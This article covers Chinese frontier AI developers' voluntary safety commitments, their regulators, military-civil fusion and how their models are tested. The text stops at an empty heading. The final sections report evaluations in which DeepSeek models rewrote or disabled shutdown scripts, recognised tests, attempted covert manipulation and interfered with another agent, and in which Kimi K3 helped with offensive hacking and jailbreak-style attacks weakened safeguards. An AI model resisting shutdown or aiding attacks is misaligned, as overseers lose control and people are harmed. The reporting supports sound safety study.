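# Chinese frontier AI developers' safety commitments and wartime mobilization

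## The developers, their regulators and military-civil fusion

China's frontier AI developers are companies that train their own general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed voluntary safety commitments. Developers must also file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI, before offering it to the Chinese public. The same companies fall under a state strategy for turning civilian technology to military use, and under a National Defense Mobilization Law that the legislature revised in August 2026. It is unclear how the safety rules and the state's military claims on these companies would interact in a war, especially one over Taiwan, because no such war has happened.

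### The developers

Eight companies matter most in late 2026. None of them is a state-owned enterprise.

| Developer | Main models | Ownership | Example of published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V series | Private, under its founder's control | V4 (2026) |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Public (New York and Hong Kong) | Qwen3 (2025) |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Private | Kimi K3 (2026) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM | Public (Hong Kong) | GLM-4.5 (2025) |
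| MiniMax | MiniMax M and H series | Public (Hong Kong) | MiniMax-M2 (2025) |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Public (Hong Kong) | Hunyuan-Large (2024) |
| Baidu | Ernie | Public (New York and Hong Kong) | Ernie 4.5 (2025) |
| ByteDance | Doubao, Seedance | Private | Seed-OSS (2025) |

Open weights are model parameters that a developer publishes so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. All eight companies have released some, but for the first four in the table openness is close to a business model. Wang (2026), in *China's GenAI race shifts to open source ecosystems*, treats those four as the core of a distinct Chinese approach. According to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, Kimi K3 ranked third in overall intelligence on tests by the evaluator Artificial Analysis when Moonshot published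 its weights in July 2026, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Once a developer publishes weights, it cannot recall them or see who runs them, whether a student or an army.

DeepSeek's ownership shows how the state can invest in a private developer without taking it over. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that DeepSeek's founder, the hedge fund billionaire Liang Wenfeng, had spent years refusing outside investors and still controlled nearly the whole company in May 2026. In the company's first outside round, which closed in June, investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes and may not sell for five years. According to The Decoder, the one exception was a state-backed AI investment fund, which bought its stake directly and kept its voting rights. Outlook Business' *China's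 AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* put that stake at about $150 million. At a valuation of about $50 billion, that is roughly 0.3% of the company, too little to give the state much voting power.

DeepSeek then raised about $15 billion more in October from investors including some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Tencent, a competitor, is also among its largest backers. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Considers Doubling Funding Round to $15 Billion* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were considering stock market listings for 2027.

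### The agencies

The CAC writes and enforces the rules for public AI services. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, so the same body carries out party and state supervision. It relies on TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, for technical detail. Companies help TC260 draft the standards and risk frameworks.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) mainly promotes the sector's growth. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models and publishes benchmarks. The ministry also oversees the agency that manages China's defence industry, so it has both civilian and military responsibilities. The Ministry of Commerce licenses exports of controlled technology. The Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, commands China's armed forces,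 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and has no role in approving public chatbots.

Officials and developers meet in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the body behind the 2024 safety commitments. Four agencies, including the industry ministry and the CAC, set it up in October 2017. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, counted 511 companies among its 567 named members, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance. But state-owned enterprises and government bodies held nearly half the places in the top tier of vice-chairs. Luong and Arnold thought it reasonable to assume that the alliance follows the central government's priorities where these differ from the industry's. The membership list they used dates from March 2020, before most of today's frontier developers existed or had become prominent.

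### Anquan, catastrophic risk and loss of control

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety (preventing accidents) and security (protection against enemies and disorder), so a translator has to pick one or write both. A reader who sees "AI safety" in an English translation therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the Chinese drafters were concerned about malfunctioning models or politically forbidden answers.

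The Chinese title of the 2024 commitments promises AI *anquan*, which the official English text renders as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, read the pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western developers agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, objected in 2025, pointing to standards that the CAC had released that March with input from 10 of the 17 signatories. The standards list 31 main *anquan* risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. The group concluded that the signatories probably also put political security first when they made the pledge.

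That inference is plausible but not conclusive, because companies that help write rules for public chatbots may still mean something else by the same word in a pledge about frontier models. It is safer to rely on the tests each document prescribes than on the label. "Safety testing" can mean checks of a model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour or its safeguards, and a model that reliably avoids forbidden topics may still be able to help someone make a pathogen.

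Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass harm, for example from AI-aided biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some writers define catastrophic risk more broadly. China Media Project cites the AI safety writer Benjamin Hilton, who includes AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information. Under that definition, part of what the CAC requires in the name of *anquan* would itself be a hazard.

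### From military-civil fusion to the "integrated national strategic system"

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state strategy of joining civilian and military technology, industry and talent. An earlier policy mostly put military industry to civilian use. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) recounts that in 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged military-linked state enterprises to make civilian goods, to help the economy and make arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and from 2017 a high-level party commission ran it.

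Xi wanted the PLA to draw on technology from the wider economy, and he wanted firms outside the old defence conglomerates to compete for military contracts. AI was among the chief targets from early on. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania 2023), testimony to a US congressional commission, lists AI, robotics and quantum technology as fields where the effort has concentrated.

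As foreign criticism of military-civil fusion grew, the authorities censored the term in 2019, according to Cheung's *National Strategic Integration* (2023). McFaul and colleagues are more cautious. They find that officials use the term less in public, but they call the reasons unclear and see the same goals as before. Xi had already used the replacement phrase, "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", at a meeting of the fusion commission in 2017. Cheung counted fewer than 20 mentions of the new phrase a year in major Chinese outlets from 2017 to 2021, and 127 in the first nine months of 2023.

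The jump followed a March 2023 speech to military delegates, in which Xi said the aim was to coordinate economic development better with defence needs. China Daily's *Build up strategic capabilities, Xi says* (2023) gives the official English wording, "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", which is easy to mistake for a separate policy. The phrase has stayed in use, and Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* connects it with party documents from late 2025 on bringing new technologies into the armed forces.

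Cheung thinks the change is more than a new name. In Cheung's account, military-civil fusion has become one component of a larger scheme that also includes the economic development plans, the science programmes and the national security strategy. The scheme's priorities appear to include preparing for wartime contingencies and stepping up mobilization. But the old fusion commission is also in charge of the new scheme, and Cheung found no major official policy document that sets it out. This description rests largely on Xi's speech and on articles by Chinese military scholars, so its outline is more certain than its details.

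### What a private firm has to do

A strategy of this kind sets goals for Chinese officials. American officials and researchers have disagreed sharply about whether it also binds companies. Mike Pence, as US vice president, said that companies in China must share their technologies with the military "by law and presidential fiat". Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said much the same in January 2020.

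*Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, rebuts in detail the claim that Chinese law compels participation in military-civil fusion. CNAS found no statute that does so. The constitutional amendment that some Americans cited was to the Communist Party's constitution, which binds party members, and it only lists fusion among several strategies. Legislators had a draft law on fusion by 2018, but it made little progress. Chinese experts complained that the lack of a legal basis was holding the strategy back.

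Broader laws exist, such as Article 11 of the National Security Law of 2015, which obliges enterprises and citizens to safeguard national security. CNAS judged that officials could interpret such vague clauses broadly, but that the clauses were too vague to support a working system of forced technology transfer. In practice, it saw mostly incentives. Since 2015 the authorities and their partners had set up more than 35 investment funds for military-civil fusion, with planned capital of over $68.5 billion, though some of that money may have existed only in the announcements.

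CNAS also conceded that if the Chinese government or military badly wants a technology that a company holds, it can get it regardless of the law. But it argued that such pressure works for a single item and fails as a way to get thousands of firms to cooperate. Companies also stall. When the CAC asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated and then delivered it printed on paper. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank user data for a credit-scoring programme.

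Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2% of private high-tech companies did defence work. Companies with foreign investors could not obtain the licences needed for full participation, an obstacle that matters particularly for the big developers. This evidence is more than five years old and predates the boom in generative AI. McFaul and colleagues found that many of the PLA's AI suppliers in 2023 and 2024 had no declared state ownership, but could not say whether the fusion strategy had brought them in.

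Hoffman takes a stronger view in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* (2026), which discusses the April draft of the mobilization law. Hoffman argues that AI developers answer directly to the state's wartime planning, and that the legal system treats a model such as Kimi K3 as an asset to be mobilized. The two accounts differ partly because CNAS was describing ordinary peacetime cooperation, while Hoffman is mainly concerned with what the state prepares for an emergency. But they also disagree about peacetime. Hoffman holds that integration into the mobilization system is a continuous requirement, in force before any war, whereas CNAS found that companies mostly stayed out of defence work and faced few consequences.

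Inclusion on the US government's list of Chinese military companies is, on its own, weak evidence that a developer works for the PLA. The Pentagon added Tencent in 2025 and Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. The criteria for a "military-civil fusion contributor" include affiliation with the industry ministry, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains, and that ministry deals with many civilian technology companies. Alibaba denies any military link and has sued. The ruling it won in October 2026 concerned its lobbyists and left the listing in place, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026).

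### Evidence about a war that has not happened

Claims about what these developers would do in a war are conditional and have to rest on legal texts, peacetime conduct or precedents. Legal texts are the best guide to what the state could order, but they are less useful for predicting what it would order, because Chinese legislators tend to write broadly and leave specifics to later regulations.

Peacetime conduct covers what developers test and publish, what the PLA buys and how companies respond when officials pressure them. Didi's printouts are evidence that a firm can delay officials' access to user data in peacetime, but it would be rash to expect the same latitude during a blockade or an invasion.

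Governments have redirected civilian industry or relaxed their usual checks under pressure before. Cheung regards the response to Covid-19 as an early test of China's integrated system, and notes that Chinese commanders have been studying the war in Ukraine to learn how military, financial and technological conflict combine. Neither case involved a state taking charge of a frontier model.

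## The voluntary safety commitments of 2024 and 2025

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese signatories endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance's six safety promises, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that follows AI safety in China and works with some of the institutions it writes about. In July 2025 a network of state-backed institutes issued a revised version with a seventh promise. Three Chinese developers have also joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All three sets of commitments are voluntary, and only the Seoul commitments include a promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

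### The six clauses of December 2024

In the first clause of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), each company promises to name a leader responsible for safety, set up a team to assess risks, and manage those risks from development through deployment. Each company also promises to set "realistic" risk baselines, but it chooses those baselines itself. The Chinese wording is closer to "baselines that fit practical needs". Companies that release open-source models must take "appropriate" safety measures, but the clause gives no examples. This is a serious gap because developers cannot recall model weights once they publish them.

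Clause two calls for specialists to red-team each model before its release or update, attacking it as a hostile user might to find its failures. For large models, the testing priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These are mostly tests of whether a model behaves reliably in ordinary commercial use. The clause names no dangerous capability, so a company could run all of these tests without learning whether its model helps a user make a pathogen or break into a power grid.

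The clauses on data and infrastructure are more concrete. Companies promise to detect data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt material in the training data. They also promise to encrypt operational data, restrict access to it and stop their models from leaking business secrets or users' files. For infrastructure, they agree to run regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and keep a response plan that assigns responsibility when something goes wrong. Neither clause mentions the theft of model weights.

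Under clause five, on transparency, a company discloses its safety governance measures and describes a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations. The company can use model documentation or the service agreement to warn the public of risks. It does not have to publish test results.

In the last clause, signatories promise to study risks in new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and in robots. "Uncontrollable elements" is the closest the December text comes to mentioning loss of control. Because the clause is about research, a company with a worrying finding would be obliged to share it but not to delay a release.

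### Who signed and who did not

Seven of the eight leading developers are on the China AI Industry Alliance's list: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. ByteDance appears only through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, so it is somewhat unclear whether the parent company considers itself bound. The other ten companies on the list are Huawei, Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, 4Paradigm, 01.AI, the security company 360, China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

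Moonshot and StepFun, another developer of large models, are not on the list. Moonshot's absence has become more important since the company published the weights of Kimi K3 in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) records that Moonshot's chief executive had already raised the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions" at a Beijing conference in June 2024. At the same event, the head of Baichuan, which is also absent from the list, compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs as a possible cause of human extinction. The alliance described the 17 as the first companies to sign, so a company missing from the list in December 2024 had not necessarily refused.

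### The framework of July 2025

The revised text came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT and secretary-general of the alliance, presented it with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and a government think tank. They issued it under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), founded in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the association as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

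According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference, the first five commitments did not change. The English version replaced "safety" with "security and safety" in many places, while the Chinese title kept the single word *anquan*. The substantive changes are in clause six and a new clause seven.

Under clause six of CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), companies now commit to preventing risks "in frontier fields" as well as researching them, and to assessing how people might abuse AI systems in high-risk scenarios. This strengthens the text on misuse and moves it towards covering catastrophic misuse, but the revision also dropped the references to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements", which weakens it on loss of control. The text does not define a frontier field or a high-risk scenario. Concordia AI noted that Yu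 warned at the same session that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, so the drafters probably had such weapons in mind, although the text does not mention them.

Clause seven is about international cooperation. Signatories are to join global discussions of AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. The clause also covers public education and training to narrow the gap between countries and people that have access to AI and those that do not. It does not commit signatories to joint testing or to telling foreign governments about a dangerous model.

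It is hard to establish whether any company signed this version. According to the preamble, CnAISDA's members wrote the pledge, and Concordia AI lists only universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks as founding members. CnAISDA's text has no list of companies attached. CAICT, however, promised in its announcement to work with "signatory companies" to put the framework into practice. A website that CAICT and the alliance launched at the time listed five additional signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. Moonshot was not among them. The site reported on the six original commitments, so the safest reading is that 22 companies have accepted the December promises and only the drafters have clearly accepted the July additions.

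### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, commit each company to setting thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, a decision that neither Chinese document requires. The company explains how it chose the thresholds and gives examples. It assesses its models against the thresholds and identifies safeguards that would keep the risk below them. If no safeguard can, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. It also had to publish a safety framework setting all this out before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

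| | December 2024 commitments | July 2025 framework | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Only "baselines" that each company sets, with no stated consequence | Same | Required for severe risks |
| Promise not to deploy above them | No | No | Yes, if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough |
| Published safety framework | No, only general disclosure | No, only general disclosure | Yes |
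| Protection of unreleased weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Chinese companies | 17 at first, 22 by July 2025 | No list attached | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

The Seoul commitments have loopholes too. Companies choose their own thresholds, may change their approach if they explain why in public, and can withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk if disclosed.

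Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records an update to the list on the same day. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu did not join in that round.

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) sees good reason to believe that the Chinese drafters worked directly from the Seoul text, because both texts contain promises on red-teaming, transparency and safety research, sometimes in identical words. Singer also writes that China often launches a domestic version of an idea before joining an international one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley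 Declaration, the statement from the British AI summit of November 2023.

Singer also noticed that the drafters had left out red lines, and suggested an economic reason. A crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic had hurt the sector, so officials wanted to show that they were embracing AI, and red lines might have looked like overregulation. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the rest of the text. Singer found the text more thorough than the Seoul commitments on data and infrastructure, and it includes a line on open-source releases.

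If Singer is right, the drafters chose to leave out thresholds, because the Seoul commitments they used as a template included them. But the stronger Seoul text has not produced better results in China. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, found that none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had fulfilled their commitments, and called compliance elsewhere patchy. Until a company publishes its thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether a release has crossed them.

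### The disclosures and the argument over them

At the end of 2024, the domestic commitments had no timetable, according to Concordia AI's review of the year. CAICT soon asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both documents set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level calls for, which the domestic commitments do not require.

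The results appeared on the new website in July 2025, as short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI judged them "relatively generic" and found little detail about what any single company did. That criticism carries some weight because Concordia AI is not hostile to the project. It had described CAICT's spring request as a sign of serious intent.

A commentary in AI Frontiers was harsher. It acknowledged that the December commitments closely follow the Seoul ones, but described China's efforts on catastrophic risk as embryonic. It also noted that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments in July 2025.

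A reader of the article called this highly misleading, saying there was no second round to sign, only the alliance's plan for future work. DeepSeek and other major companies had also just disclosed how they were implementing the original promises, seven months after making them.

The reply looks stronger on the narrow question of DeepSeek. CAICT's announcement describes disclosure and test verification as future work, and the website added its five newcomers to the original 17, which include DeepSeek. DeepSeek's absence from the July launch is therefore weak evidence that it had backed away from the commitments. But prompt disclosure does not address the complaint that the commitments are thin. A pooled list of 43 practices can show that CAICT followed up and that companies responded, but not whether DeepSeek tested a particular model for biological or cyber misuse, what it found, or whether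 it would have delayed the release.

Voluntary disclosure to foreign organisations has also been uneven. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer a 2026 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that grades developers on safety. Two companies outside China, xAI and Mistral, did not answer it either.

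Later Chinese pledges have dealt with agents, which the July framework had dropped. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact on how agents handle personal information, with Baidu among the companies involved, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, launched a broader convention on agent development. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, none of which limits dangerous capabilities. They include security defences, internal oversight and user protection, as well as compatibility between products, shared infrastructure and faster adoption by industry.

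### Who checks, and what a breach costs

The December commitments set no penalty for a company that breaks them. The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text provides no auditor, complaints procedure or way to expel a member. Concordia AI also found no binding enforcement measures.

In practice, CAICT does whatever checking there is. It collects the companies' reports, has promised to verify some of their claims through testing, and runs its own safety assessments. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the first batch for 2026, for which CAICT invited companies to register. A voluntary assessment is a weak check on companies with something to hide, and it is unclear whether a poor result would count as a breach of the commitments.

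American developers have made promises that are just as hard to enforce. The heads of several companies, including Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, the accord includes no penalties either, although President Trump called it morally binding. Unlike the Chinese commitments, it requires independent outside reviewers and oversight by a board committee and names cyber, biological and chemical threats as priorities.

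Chinese companies may face more pressure to comply than the lack of formal penalties suggests. CAICT, the industry ministry's institute, provides the alliance's secretariat. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that CAICT also has a central role in writing national AI standards, so a company that ignores it is ignoring an institution that will help shape its future obligations. Singer describes a precedent from 2019 and 2020, when working groups of the alliance, led by CAICT officials, produced recommendations and a joint industry pledge that later formed the basis of binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A developer might reasonably treat the 2024 commitments as an early draft of regulation, though no regulation has yet turned them into a duty to withhold a dangerous model.

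These ties also mean that no organization independent of the state is there to defend the commitments. CnAISDA does not fill that role. An official of China's main economic planning agency has confirmed that it has government support, but AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff or budget and was mainly a platform for talking to foreigners. If the government decided it urgently needed a model, neither body would be well placed to object in public.

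### Military use, emergencies and war

None of the three texts mentions military use, national emergency or war. The December commitments do call for "emergency response procedures", but these are for security incidents in a company's own infrastructure. "High-risk scenarios" in the July framework could in principle include a battlefield, but the clause is about abuse, and a Chinese official would be unlikely to describe the PLA's use of a model as abuse. The omission is not peculiar to Chinese drafting, since the Seoul text shares it.

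A signatory can therefore sell a model to the armed forces without breaking its commitments. But the commitments do not exempt such sales. Read literally, the promise to red-team a model before release covers a version for the PLA as much as a public chatbot. The drafters probably did not consider military sales, since the whole document is about commercial products. This omission has become more noticeable since then. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers listed the industry's turn to military use as an emerging risk.

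The texts also have no clause that suspends them in a crisis, so on paper they would still apply during a war over Taiwan. That would probably make little difference, because the state cannot enforce them and a company can abandon them without penalty. A developer told to deliver a model within days could legally shorten its testing, unless some other rule required the tests. It would also have no promise about deployment limits to cite in its defence, unless it was one of the three that signed at Seoul.

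Even Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI would be in an awkward position in a war, because the government demanding a model could also be advising its developer on how much risk is tolerable. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' text provides for companies to take advice on their risk thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate". It defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered, which for these three is China.

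## How Chinese developers test their models

The 2024 commitments call for red-teaming before a release but let companies keep the results private. Public evidence of what Chinese developers test comes mostly from model cards (the documents that accompany a model), company announcements and outside evaluators. This evidence is most complete for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, all released in the second half of 2026. This peacetime record would be the baseline for judging whether a war had changed testing.

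### Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would take two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Until it released the weights, Z.ai could still watch for misuse and change the safeguards. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, speaking to Reuters, knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

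Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training, the further training of a base model. GLM-5.3 set a new best score on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, and more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on benchmarks for exploiting them. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) describes an update that focused on cybersecurity as well as coding and long tasks, so Z.ai presumably intended some improvement and was probably surprised by its size.

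Z.ai therefore measured at least one dangerous capability before it released the weights, and it published the scores. But the model card presents them next to the coding results as improvements on the previous model, although higher scores also indicate a greater potential for harm.

It is less clear what Z.ai did with the two weeks. In a post quoted by eWeek, the company said it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests while supporting legitimate defensive testing. Z.ai announced the length of the delay before it had finished the extra evaluation. This suggests that it had largely decided to publish and was using the time to improve the safeguards, though it could have extended the delay. Z.ai promised at Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June, found that the company had no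 published safety framework. Outsiders therefore had no threshold to compare the cyber scores with.

GLM-5.3 also shows a problem with testing open weights only at release. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had published on 16 June, and all of its gains come from post-training. An evaluator who tested GLM-5.2 in June could not have measured how much cyber ability further training would add. Other organisations can also train the public weights further, and Z.ai cannot test the resulting models.

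### Moonshot's Kimi K3 and its limits on offensive cyber use

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the model when the weights had not yet been released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, so it provides no evidence about biological misuse or loss of control.

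K3 was some way behind the best American models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing. The most cyber-capable comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The agencies tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so these figures compare capability alone. The figures are uncertain because the way K3 was hosted limited which tests the agencies could run, and their overall estimate relied on a single benchmark. According to Lawfare's summary of the evaluation, K3 was roughly level with American frontier models from about six months earlier.

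The findings on safeguards were more damaging. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations, and Forkast quotes the agencies as finding that it helped "without pushback". Moonshot published the weights and a technical report on 27 July, as planned. The eleven-day gap was almost as long as Z.ai's, but Moonshot apparently had not attributed it to safety, since Wagner knew of no developer that had done so before GLM-5.3.

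Moonshot did more with its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it introduced the model on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Filtering the data suits an open model better than refusals or outside filters, because Moonshot could not enforce those after publication.

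The measures had only a modest effect. On Moonshot's internal benchmark, which involves finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without them. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, so it is better at hacking than the model that worried British and American testers in July.

Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative, so as the strongest models elsewhere get better at hacking, Moonshot can release models that are better at it too. The standard also covers only cyber risk.

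Chinese officials proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before the announcement (discussed in the section on model weights). The proposal probably did not cause the filtering, because Moonshot must have chosen its training data earlier, but it may have encouraged the company to talk about it.

### DeepSeek's outside evaluations

DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 on 13 August, according to Faisal's *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (2026). The fullest public safety evaluation of the model, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), came out fifteen weeks later, on 26 November. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation. The report states that Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings.

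Those are good terms for a commissioned report, and the unflattering results suggest that Concordia AI used its freedom. The testers had less access than an internal team would, because they worked through an API, the interface software developers use to send requests to a model, and could not inspect the model's inner workings. Concordia AI also monitors DeepSeek's models in its own regular reports, so it now grades a paying client.

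The evaluation tested V4 Pro in five areas, which were cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models. It could help a user find and exploit vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology it beat human baselines on some benchmarks, and Concordia AI thought it might reduce the knowledge needed for certain tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's.

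However, V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when testers tried persistently to get round its safeguards. Guardrails, the extra protections that a service can add around a model, improved robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. With guardrails on, V4 Pro did as well as or better than comparable open models, but people who run the weights on their own machines do not have to add them. Concordia AI concludes that a less capable model is not necessarily safer to deploy. This counts against the view that Chinese models matter less because they trail American ones.

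Press coverage focused on a test of whether V4 Pro would resist being shut down. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting these figures because the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, especially on two well-known benchmarks, one of which was the shutdown test. The result is a reason for more testing, not a forecast of how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use. Concordia AI also found that the model had limited ability to replicate itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods.

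Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, got a similar figure for a newer model, V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

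The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that much of the problem comes from how the model handles unclear priorities, and that plain instructions help a great deal. This result is less reassuring for an agent working unattended, because whoever sets the task has to think of the instruction beforehand. Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, which makes its agreement with Concordia AI on the main points more valuable. Both found an improvement on earlier DeepSeek models, remaining problems with shutdown, and signs that the models recognised tests, which were frequent in Fangcun's tests.

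Both groups published after the release, so their findings could not have affected DeepSeek's decision to release the model they tested, though they could affect its decision about the next one. The studies don't show what DeepSeek itself checked before 13 August. The company had completed an official registration for open release by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), but that procedure concerns the export of technology.

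### Other tests by foreign governments

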